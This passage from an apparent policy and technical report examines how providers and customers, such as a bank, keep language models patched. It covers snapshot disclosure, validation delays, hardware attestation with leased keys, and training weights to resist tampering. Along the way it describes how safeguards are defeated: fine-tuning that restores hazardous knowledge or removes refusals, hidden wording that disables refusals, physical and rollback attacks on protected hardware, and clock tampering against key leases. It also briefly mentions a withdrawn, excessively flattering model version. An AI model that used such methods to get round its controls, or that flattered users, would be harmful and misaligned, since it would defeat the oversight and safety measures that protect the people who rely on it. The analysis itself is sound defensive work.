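| Publish safety measurements | 7 |
| Document a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Permit outside benchmarking in their terms | 3 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot tested in a safety report | 1 |
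| Let an outsider match the running model to its safety report | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers request snapshots with dates in their names. The report doesn't specify which snapshot was tested, so developers can't match the results to a particular one. Anthropic was the only provider to name a snapshot that customers can request, but outsiders still have to take the company's word that its servers are running it.

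These figures measure disclosure, so they can't show how often providers change a model silently. Some of the best-documented changes were disclosed. DeepSeek pointed the name "deepseek-chat" at one new model after another, with ten releases in nineteen months, and recorded them in public release notes. Meta's score may be low partly because its service was open only to a limited group for some of the study. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that customers of hosted models can't check for themselves whether the model they use is the one the provider tested.

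Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host other firms' models. One of them, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the files are identical bit for bit. Abraham and Bucknall left out open models that their developers don't also host, because a provider can't silently change a file on somebody else's disk. The bank can compute a hash of its checkpoint in a few minutes. If the provider published the hash of the tested checkpoint in its safety report, which would take almost no effort, the bank could complete the check that no hosted customer in the study could make.

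### Validation in banks and medical devices

Banks often cite regulation as their reason for changing models slowly. For fifteen years the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it, with the agreement of two other bank regulators. Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking that it performs as expected and finding its limits. It also validates vendors' models and documents any changes it makes to them. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often the model changes, so a bank that pins a version can rely on its validation for longer.

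The guidance gives only limited support to a slow schedule. It isn't enforceable, and its drafters expected it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes a language model that drafts letters, because the technology is new and changing fast. Each bank is left to decide on suitable controls for it. Regulators can still act against a bank for unsafe practices, but the guidance doesn't require the bank to test a new checkpoint for a month.

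The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, does address generative AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. The OCC advises them to judge a system by the consequences of failure and how much freedom the system has. On this view, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that is only used for internal drafting. The bank's letter tool is close to the second case, though the letters go to customers. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advises clients that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. A US bank that validates for 30 days has therefore largely chosen that period, and can choose a shorter one for safety fixes.

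The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device seek approval for future changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks each might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later release those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The bank and its provider could write a similar plan into their contract. They couldn't have predicted the hidden wording that disables the model's refusals, but they could have agreed in advance on tests for any update that restores refusals, and on the scores it would need for the bank to install it at once.

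### The cost in days

Suppose the bank takes 30 days to validate a new version and changes its systems only once every 90 days. A fix arrives at some random point in that cycle. After validation, the bank waits between 0 and 90 days for the next change window, or 45 on average. The average delay is

30 + 90/2 = 75 days

If 100 sites work this way, their total exposure is 100 × 75 = 7,500 site-days, where a site-day is one site using the faulty version for one day. If the same 100 sites use a hosted service that the provider corrects in two days, the total is 200 site-days. The table shows how the total depends on the schedule. All the figures are illustrative.

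| Validation | Change windows | Average delay | Exposure at 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Every 90 days | 75 days | 7,500 site-days |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 45 days | 4,500 site-days |
| 5 days | Every 90 days | 50 days | 5,000 site-days |
| 5 days | Any day | 5 days | 500 site-days |
| Hosted fix | Not applicable | 2 days | 200 site-days |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

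- Every site runs the faulty version, hears of the fix on the day it is ready and starts validating immediately.
- The fix passes validation the first time.
- No site switches the model off or adds a filter while it waits.
- The hosted fix reaches every customer, whichever version they have pinned.

The last assumption often fails. If the correction is in the weights and the provider never changes a snapshot, as Anthropic promises, customers who have pinned the old snapshot keep the faulty weights until they move to another. If the provider retires the snapshot with 60 days' notice and all 100 hosted customers wait until the last day, they run faulty weights for a total of 6,000 site-days, which isn't much better than the banks' total. The hosted provider's main advantage is that it can add a filter in front of all its hosted models in two days, which can protect those customers until they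 move.

The wait also varies widely around the average. A fix that arrives 30 days before a change window goes in after 30 days, but one that arrives a day later misses that window and waits 119 days. If all 100 sites use the same calendar, a single fix can involve anywhere from 3,000 to 12,000 site-days of waiting. Waits for different fixes also overlap. With four safety fixes a year and an average wait of 75 days for each, a site would have an average of about 0.8 known faults outstanding at any moment (4 × 75 / 365).

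Site-days measure exposure rather than harm. A hundred banks may lose nothing from a fault that no criminal has discovered, while a single bank may lose a great deal in an afternoon. Delay can also help, because some updates are worse than the version they replace. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, so a bank on a 75-day schedule would never have installed it.

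The same schedule would cause trouble with a hosted model. The bank's delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 and 120 days, so if it began work only when Anthropic gave 60 days' notice, it would miss the deadline two times out of three. OpenAI's usual six months would always be enough. A bank with slow change windows therefore has to start testing a replacement before it gets notice, or make exceptions to its own calendar. It can avoid both if it holds the model files, but this leaves the fault in place.

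### Pinning the weights and updating the safeguards

The bank could keep its checkpoint fixed and let the filters around it change, as Anthropic already does with its hosted models. To catch the hidden wording, the provider would send the bank a new filter rule, and the bank would test it on last quarter's letters to see how many legitimate ones it blocked. If the test took five days and the bank installed filters on any working day, total exposure across 100 sites before the new filter was in place would fall to about 500 site-days.

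The filter is a separate program, so it can make the system safer without changing the model's knowledge or skills. But employees use the model and the filter together, and an overcautious filter can make the whole system less useful. If the fraud team can no longer get a warning letter drafted because it contains the word "password", the bank has lost a capability even though the model's weights haven't changed. The filter is also a stopgap, and the bank will eventually need corrected weights.

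### Separate safety and capability releases

Companies that sell ordinary software often release security fixes separately from new features. An engineer can correct one faulty function and check line by line that the rest of the program is unchanged. Customers of AI models would also like to receive fixes separately, but a language model has no separate function for refusing requests, so a change meant for one behaviour can affect others.

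Providers can apparently keep the side effects small without eliminating them. Li and colleagues' patch barely lowered a general knowledge score, but Han and Takahashi's made models refuse more harmless requests. A provider could honestly call a release "safety only" if it started from the customer's existing version, changed as little as possible and published test results from before and after. The label would then describe only what the tests measured, with no guarantee that the model still summarises the bank's letters as well as before.

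How regulators define a significant change will affect this too. Abraham and Bucknall propose, as example thresholds, that a provider should fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in capability or a significant change in what it refuses, but need only log a change to a filter. A safety patch is supposed to change what a model refuses, so a successful one could require a full re-evaluation, the slowest procedure. Any such rule probably needs an exception that lets providers release urgent corrections first and fully evaluate them afterward.

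Hosted providers now mostly bundle safety improvements with new capabilities. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to customers leaving Opus 4.5, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to those leaving GPT-4o. A customer who waits until a model is retired gets both at once, along with everything else that has changed since that version.

### A fast path for urgent fixes

The bank could keep its normal schedule for ordinary updates and use a shorter one for serious faults. Federal Reserve guidance offers a useful precedent, although it doesn't cover generative AI. Under that guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should tell the people affected about the model's limits and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

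For the faulty letter tool, the bank might spend five days running the provider's attack prompts and a few hundred typical letters, then install the fix outside the usual window. People would read every draft until the full 30-day validation was finished. This cuts the average delay from 75 days to 5. Because the bank watches for side effects after installing the fix, a fast path can work even if safety and capability aren't fully separable, as long as the side effects are small enough to tolerate for a month. A patch to the existing version is a good candidate, but a model two generations newer isn't, even if the provider announces both as safety improvements.

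The bank also has to decide who may declare an emergency. If every update counts as one, the bank ends up testing less than it did before. But if only a committee that meets monthly can declare an emergency, an urgent update may take as long as a routine one.

### Support windows with an end date

A provider could promise to correct a version until a set date and advise customers to stop using it after that. The bank would get safety fixes for the version it has already validated, and it would know when it has to replace that version.

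This makes the provider responsible for separating safety from capability. It has to make and test a correction for each old version, since a patch made for one set of weights may do little on another. In early December 2026 Anthropic listed five active versions of Claude Opus and one more awaiting retirement. A provider that released local models at that pace and supported each for a year might have to prepare the same fix six times. It could reduce the work by choosing one version a year for long support and telling banks to pin it, while customers who want the newest capabilities take the others.

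The end date also has to give the slowest customers enough time to switch. With 30 days of validation and 90-day windows, a bank can need 120 days to change versions, so the provider should release the replacement at least four months before support for the old version ends. If the bank misses the date, its copy will keep running without further fixes. A contract can oblige the bank to stop using the old version, but forcing it to stop would require a technical control.

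## Can hardware control which weights run?

A bank that ignores a support deadline can keep running the old version because it has an unencrypted copy of the weights and a machine to run them on. The provider could instead encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that proves what software it is running. The bank would still own the machine, but it could run only the versions for which the provider would supply a key.

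Hardware for controlling which weights run already exists. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that keeps code and data secret from the machine's other software and, within limits, from the machine's owner. Vendors sell it both to keep the customer's data from the operator and to keep the provider's weights from the customer, and they often blur the two purposes in their announcements.

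### Whose secrets does the hardware protect?

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes two protections that a system can offer separately. "Confidential data" means that only the user and the model can read the prompts and answers, while "confidential model" means that only the model's owner can read the weights. One use the paper lists for a confidential model is running it on a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer.

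AWS's "Zero Operator Access" mainly serves the first. AWS promises that nobody can log in to the host machines in its cloud or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that may share a real one with others). Staff who maintain a host can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWS (2026) has also made the restriction legally binding by writing it into its service terms. For the AI Factories, Amazon says Nitro v7 provides Zero Operator Access on both Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium chips.

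These measures restrain AWS's staff but not the bank's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats them as a separate problem and suggests that customers who want to shut out their own staff build a specially configured machine image.

Whether the same hardware can protect a model's weights depends on who the customer is. When a company rents a machine to run its own model, the weights are part of the customer's data, and AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS wanted to keep them from whoever operates the infrastructure. If Anthropic is the customer, Nitro keeps Claude's weights from AWS's staff. But in an AI Factory, the bank is the customer and the machines are in its building, so Anthropic needs to keep the weights from the bank too.

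Little is public about how Nitro v7 helps with that. It is the seventh generation of a card that takes over networking, storage and other background work from a server's main processor. In the launch speech, AWS's chief executive mentioned security in general terms and gave figures only for the card's networking, such as a bandwidth of 1.6 terabits a second, four times that of the previous card (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Amazon also says the card meets Anthropic's security requirements for running Claude on customers' sites, but neither company appears to have published them. The 2025 design paper gives some idea of what Anthropic might ask for, but it is a general document that predates the offer by a year and a half and doesn't describe AI Factories.

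The factories also have a simpler protection. AWS's staff run the machines, so the bank's employees never get a login to them. That should stop an employee from copying the weights over the network, but it doesn't protect against somebody opening the case.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

A model can't yet run practically while its weights stay encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but consider it too immature for large-scale inference. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the aim is to do so only where the machine's owner can't read them.

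Vinjam and Narukulla include a scheme of this kind in their proposal for local inference, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one in more detail. If the provider used the more detailed design to send version 8 of its model to the hypothetical bank, the delivery would work like this:

1. The provider encrypts the 140-gigabyte checkpoint and sends it to the bank. Anybody can copy the file, but it is useless without the key.
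2. The bank's server starts a small program, the loader, inside the trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash of the loader.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, which is a signed statement of what it has loaded. The attestation includes a new public key, and the matching private key exists only inside the protected environment.
4. The provider's key server checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificates and compares the hash with its list of approved loaders.
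5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it to the bank. Only the loader that asked for it can decrypt it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.

The bank's administrators can still switch the machine off or delete the file. They can't read the protected memory or attach a debugger to the loader. If they copy the encrypted checkpoint and the encrypted key to another machine, that machine can't decrypt either one.

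In Vinjam and Narukulla's version, the hardware protects the key, but the decrypted weights go to inference software that the paper doesn't require to run in a protected environment. For most of the machines it specifies, the paper requires only a TPM, a security chip that stores keys and signs measurements but doesn't shield the computer's main memory. An administrator with full control of such a machine could probably access the weights while the model was running. The scheme would stop people from casually copying a model from one laptop to another, which may be enough for a cheap model. Vinjam and Narukulla report no tests of it.

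Security depends as much on who controls the key server as on the chip. Whoever controls the server can decrypt the weights, so the provider can't let the bank run it. Renting a key service from a cloud company is convenient, but the provider has to trust that company, and an intruder who took over the provider's cloud account could change the rules for releasing the key and obtain it. A provider that runs its own server avoids these risks, but has to build it securely and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a challenging engineering task. For the most dangerous models, they cite a recommendation by the research organisation RAND to keep the key inside a protected environment from the moment it is created.

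The bank has its own worry, because a program it can't inspect will read its customers' letters and exchange encrypted messages with the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping this program, the loader, free of secrets and letting every party read its source code. The bank and the provider each build the loader from that code, using a process that always produces an identical file, and compare the hashes of their files. If these match the hash in the attestation, the bank knows that the program handling its letters was built from the code its engineers have read.

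### Graphics chips need protection too

Language models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs) or similar accelerators, so a protected environment on the main processor isn't enough. The weights also have to stay protected as they move to the accelerator and while it uses them.

Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected environment of their own. The GPU switches off its debugging and measuring features, keeps readable weights only in its private memory and produces its own attestation. In the strictest design, the key server releases the key directly to the GPU, and the main processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read. In the alternative design, a protected environment on the processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to the GPU. Both chips then hold readable weights at some point, so a flaw in either could expose them.

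Without such features, a designer can attach the accelerator to the processor's protected environment and block all other software from reaching it. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing* (2025), a talk by two AWS product managers, presented a new way to attest machines that contain GPUs or other AI chips, in order to protect models and data on those chips. AWS therefore seems to have what it would need to keep weights from a customer, but it is unclear whether it does this for Claude.

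At 16 bits, the bank's model is too large for one 80-gigabyte chip, so several chips have to share the work and exchange intermediate results calculated from the letters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the links between chips out of their design. A 4-bit copy would fit on one chip and need no such links, but only the provider could make that copy, and it would have to do so before the weights were encrypted. Customers who now shrink or fine-tune a checkpoint themselves couldn't do so with sealed weights unless the loader offered that function.

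### Requiring a minimum version

The six steps would also work for version 7, which has the hidden-wording fault. To prevent that, the provider can encrypt each version with a different key and set its key server to release keys only for version 8 or later. The bank's administrators can't switch this check off, as they could an ordinary anti-rollback check, because it runs on the provider's machine rather than theirs.

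The loader needs a minimum version as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could bring back a retired loader with a known security flaw to get at the weights. The provider therefore has to remove flawed loaders from its approved list promptly, even if the weights they load are fine. This gives the bank a second kind of update to install, though a well-designed loader can serve many models and shouldn't need frequent changes.

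A minimum-version rule can't take back a key that has already been released. If the bank's server got version 7's key last month and kept it, the server can keep running version 7 even if the provider refuses further key requests. Vinjam and Narukulla's licence has this weakness, since they describe a key that a particular device can decrypt and don't give it an expiry date.

### A key that has to be renewed

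The provider can work around this by leasing the key. The key server sends an expiry date with the key, and the loader erases both the key and the decrypted weights on that date unless it has received a renewal. The loader must be able to do this while the machine is running, because a server can run for months without a restart, and a check made only at startup could leave a withdrawn version in use for that long.

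If the provider withdraws version 7 immediately after the bank's server has renewed a 7-day lease, and the server then loses its connection, version 7 can run for at most 7 more days. But the bank's service also stops if a network failure prevents renewal for longer than the lease, even if its version has no known fault. The loader can't distinguish a customer who is avoiding an update from one with a network failure, so the maximum time a withdrawn version can run after its last renewal is always the same as the maximum time the service can run without a connection.

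If a lease lasts L days and the server renews every r days, the time left at any moment is between

L − r and L

days. With L = 7 and daily renewal, the bank can survive any outage of up to 6 days, and a withdrawn version stops within 7. If the server instead waited until the last day of each lease to renew, an outage that began that day would stop the service almost at once. Frequent renewal is therefore clearly better for the bank and costs the provider very little.

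The table shows the trade-off for several lease lengths, with exposure at 100 sites again measured in site-days.

| Lease | Longest a withdrawn version can run offline | Maximum exposure at 100 sites | Time without renewal that stops the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 100 site-days | More than 1 day |
| 7 days | 7 days | 700 site-days | More than 7 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 3,000 site-days | More than 30 days |
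| 90 days | 90 days | 9,000 site-days | More than 90 days |
| No expiry | No limit | No limit | Never |

A 7-day lease doesn't make the bank test updates any faster, although it looks far better than the 7,500 site-days of the usual update schedule. If the provider refused to renew version 7 on the day version 8 came out, the bank's old model would stop after a week. On its normal schedule, the bank would then wait another 68 days, on average, for the new one. The bank could switch in time by using the five-day fast path for urgent fixes, but only if the first test succeeded.

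For less serious faults, the provider could announce that it will renew leases on version 7 until 31 March and then only on version 8 or later. This gives a support window an end date that the provider can enforce. While the bank is connected, the loader could also check every hour for an emergency stop from the provider. A customer could avoid the stop by disconnecting the machine, but only until the lease expired.

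The lease also makes the bank dependent on the provider's key server. A local model can normally keep running during a vendor's outage, but with a 7-day lease it can do so for only a week. If the key server failed for longer, every customer's model would stop at about the same time. The bank would need a backup server or an agreed emergency extension. It might also object to a remote off-switch.

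A restart during an outage could stop the service sooner. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the loader requests the key when it needs to decrypt the weights, and some current protected environments have no permanent storage for it. After a power cut, the loader would have to request the key again. The bank gets its full seven days only if the hardware can store the key securely while the machine is off.

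### The clock, and sites with no connection

A lease expires on time only if the loader has the correct date. If the loader reads the date from the server's ordinary clock, an administrator can set that clock back and a 7-day lease will never run out. The loader needs a trusted clock, one that the machine's owner can't change. It could fetch signed time from the provider whenever it is connected, but between connections it would still need hardware that keeps correct time, even while the machine is off. All the figures in the table depend on the loader having the correct date.

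An air-gapped site weakens the scheme much further because its servers can't contact a key server. Somebody has to carry the attestation out and bring the renewed key back. If a courier comes once a quarter, the lease has to last at least 90 days, plus a few weeks for delays. A withdrawn version could then run for more than three months. The provider has no quicker way to stop it, and the loader can't check its clock against an outside source.

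A classified site may have to review the attestation before letting it out, which could take longer than the courier's journey. If the courier is delayed, a laboratory could lose its model in the middle of a project for reasons unrelated to safety. A provider might reasonably give such a customer a key with no expiry date and a contract that requires prompt updates. The hardware would still make the weights harder to copy, but the provider would rely on the site's staff to replace an old version.

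### What attestation leaves out

Attestation shows what a machine has loaded, but it can't show that the model is safe. The day before the provider's testers discovered the hidden wording, a server running version 7 would have passed every check, because the chip was genuine, the provider had approved the loader, and the weights were exactly those it had released. At most, attestation lets the provider connect a running model to a set of safety tests, so the assurance it gives depends on how good those tests are.

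Attestation also covers only what the hardware and the loader measure, so the loader should report the hashes of both the main checkpoint and any adapter the bank has added. A filter that runs outside the protected environment doesn't appear in the attestation, so the bank could switch it off without the provider noticing.

Within these limits, attestation lets the provider check which version the bank runs, whereas with ordinary updates it has to take the bank's word. Vinjam and Narukulla would go further and create a signed certificate for every answer. Each certificate records the time, the device, the precision, the version of the inference software, and hashes of the prompt, the answer and the model. The certificates form a chain, so an auditor can detect if someone later removes or changes one. If a customer of the bank complained about a letter from eight months ago, the bank could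 show which version of the model had drafted it without giving the provider the text.

However, the TPM signs these certificates without observing the model produce the answer. It signs a record supplied by the server's software, and altered software could supply a false one, so an auditor who checked only the signature would learn very little. Vinjam and Narukulla therefore have the auditor also check the TPM's measurements of the software against a known good version.

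### When the customer has the machine

A cloud company can protect its chips with guards and locked doors, but in a local deployment the customer controls physical access and may be the party the provider most wants to keep out. Designs for trusted execution environments only partly address this problem.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt a threat model from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group for this technology. Its modest goal is for the hardware to make it hard enough for a machine's owner to reach protected data that trying is "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is viable depends on the model's value, and a 70-billion-parameter model that resembles free ones is worth much less effort to steal than a leading company's best model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks built into the hardware, and accept that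 a threat model may leave some of those risks out. For models that a hostile government might try to steal, they cite RAND's requirement that the protected environment also resist physical attack.

Academic teams showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. Both companies replied that such attacks were outside the protections' intended scope. That position is defensible for a cloud data centre, where few people can touch the machines, but it doesn't help a provider that has sent its weights to somebody else's building. The attacks also matter for GPUs, because in the common design with two protected environments, the processor holds readable weights before the GPU gets them.

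AWS's public evidence for Nitro also concerns other threats. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes mathematical verification of the software that separates virtual machines on one server. According to AWS's slides, the proof covers programming errors and unauthorised flows of information between virtual machines. This is strong evidence that Nitro protects against attacks by other customers on the same server, but an AI Factory may have no other customers, and a proof about software doesn't cover a person who tampers with the hardware. AWS may have added locks, seals or alarms to the factories' racks to satisfy Anthropic, and it would have good reason not to describe them.

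Physical tampering can affect a model's behaviour as well as its secrecy. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *FATCAT* that physical interference with small edge devices could make a model stop refusing harmful requests without changing the stored weights, so a hash check of the stored file would still pass. The finding is more worrying for robots, vehicles and other equipment that strangers can reach than for the bank's servers, which are a different kind of machine and sit in a guarded room.

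The number of sites makes secrecy harder to maintain. Suppose each of 100 customers has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes the weights, and the chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% figure is invented, but one successful attack at any site is enough to expose the weights, because every site's chip decrypts the same ones. Giving each site a different key doesn't change that. By contrast, if one bank defeats the minimum-version rule on its own servers, the other 99 still update on time.

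Hardware is therefore better suited to enforcing updates than to guarding secrets. A bank that is late with a safety fix is usually busy or cautious, and is very unlikely to attack its own servers to keep an old chatbot. A lease would be enough to make that bank update, but it would not stop a thief with a decrypted copy, who can run it on ordinary machines that never contact the key server. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about protected hardware in general, and proposes adding a lock inside the weights so that a stolen copy would be useless without a key.

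## Can weights be trained to resist alteration?

The hypothetical bank already has a readable copy of its model, so hardware controls come too late, and any protection against tampering has to come from the weights themselves. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to change a model's behaviour by altering its weights.

A provider that sends one checkpoint to thousands of customers, or publishes it, has to expect that a few will try to make the model dangerous. Most customers have no wish to do so, but even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

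Much of the research relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but aren't dangerous themselves. A safeguard is meant to produce a low score, and a model that knows nothing scores about 25% because each question has four options.

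### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, a training method that starts with a model whose hazardous knowledge has already been scrambled. It then runs two loops, one that attacks the model and one that adjusts the weights so that later attacks achieve less.

In the inner loop, the training program copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the attack worked, adjusts the original weights to make the next attack work less well, and discards the copy. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times.

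If θ is the original weights and A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack A, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_tamper(A(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_tamper is high if the attacked copy has regained hazardous knowledge. L_keep is high if the original has become worse at ordinary text or if its internal activations have drifted from their starting values. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Each outer step changes the weights by

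θ_new = θ − η (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂)

where η is the step size and each g is a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The program calculates g₁ on the attacked copy but applies it to the original. This assumes that moving the original weights moves the attacked ones by the same amount, which is only roughly true, but following the effect exactly through 64 steps of training would cost far too much.

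The choice of L_tamper made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, worked better. The attacked copies' entropy then stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

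TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP scores, averaged over the attacks, and scores on unrelated exam questions. The rival is whichever of four other safeguards did best after the attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best rival after attacks | Unrelated knowledge, without and with TAR |
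|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The resistance is strong, but it lowered the model's scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, a loss that a bank would notice. A smaller λ₁ reduces both the loss and the protection. With λ₁ at 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on unrelated questions, but attacks raised its WMDP score to 39.9%.

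TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, which matter more to the bank. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

### What later tests of TAR found

Also in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-evaluated TAR and found that its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a bug that made the test attacks reuse example orders from the safeguard's training. They also found that hazardous material in the dataset meant to preserve ordinary skills had let some prompts bypass the safeguard. After they fixed both problems, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied after that.

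Resistance also depends on which attacks the developers simulated during training. One kind of attack raised the biology score to 58.7% when they left it out of training, but only to 29.7% when they included it. That is encouraging for a provider that knows which attacks to expect, but an attacker can choose a method after seeing the defence.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker more of that freedom. They tested 21 open models, including a TAR model and four other hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine tampering attacks. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's general exam score by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means fully compliant, specific and convincing help with a harmful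 request.

This is a test of refusals, so it doesn't directly contradict TAR's figures for hazardous knowledge. But Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams attack them, the best defences withstand only several hundred, so a provider shouldn't rely on a defence that only its developers have tested.

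### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Safety training added after pre-training tends to suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, and fine-tuning can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They chose not to use TAR for comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate, and because earlier evaluations had found that it resisted attacks poorly and made models less fluent.

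The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on biological threats. More than 90% of documents pass, and any with two or more of the terms go to a small classifier, which keeps or removes them. The classifier adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips it and discards every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data.

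The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. A model could score 46% on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

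The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pre-training. They showed no measurable loss in other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. The researchers expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and writing truly dangerous text might require scarcer expertise. How much such text an attacker would need is unknown.

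Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, largely prevented the models from using the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The bank's model reads whatever documents employees paste in, so filtering alone wouldn't stop it from using hazardous information in them.

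The bank's fault is also one that filtering probably can't prevent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. When other groups had filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. Writing a message that impersonates the bank takes no rare knowledge, since a model that can draft the bank's genuine letters can also draft a fake one. A provider couldn't filter out the ability to write letters and still sell the product.

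A provider has to choose what to filter before pre-training, the most expensive stage. Two later methods, SGTM (2025) and GRAM (2026), make that choice less final. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SGTM as letting hazardous text change only a designated part of the network, which the provider can delete afterwards. It describes GRAM as using separate modules to control access to particular abilities. Both methods still require training from scratch.

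### Moving knowledge into removable parts

Jin and colleagues wanted to do the same with an existing model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three open models they used, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per token.

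REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. It scales down the originals to weaken the hazardous knowledge in them. In further training, hazardous text can change the new experts but not the old ones, while general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Additional training terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. The provider then deletes those experts and runs a light clean-up that scrambles the hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model.

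As a check, the researchers deleted the same number of randomly chosen ordinary experts from one model. Its biology score fell only from 79.4% to 78.9%, whereas deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. Deleting them therefore removes specific knowledge, but most of the final reduction in the table of biology scores comes from the clean-up.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
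| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then cleaned up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Provider puts the experts back, fine-tunes, deletes them again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Somebody fine-tunes the cleaned-up model directly | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

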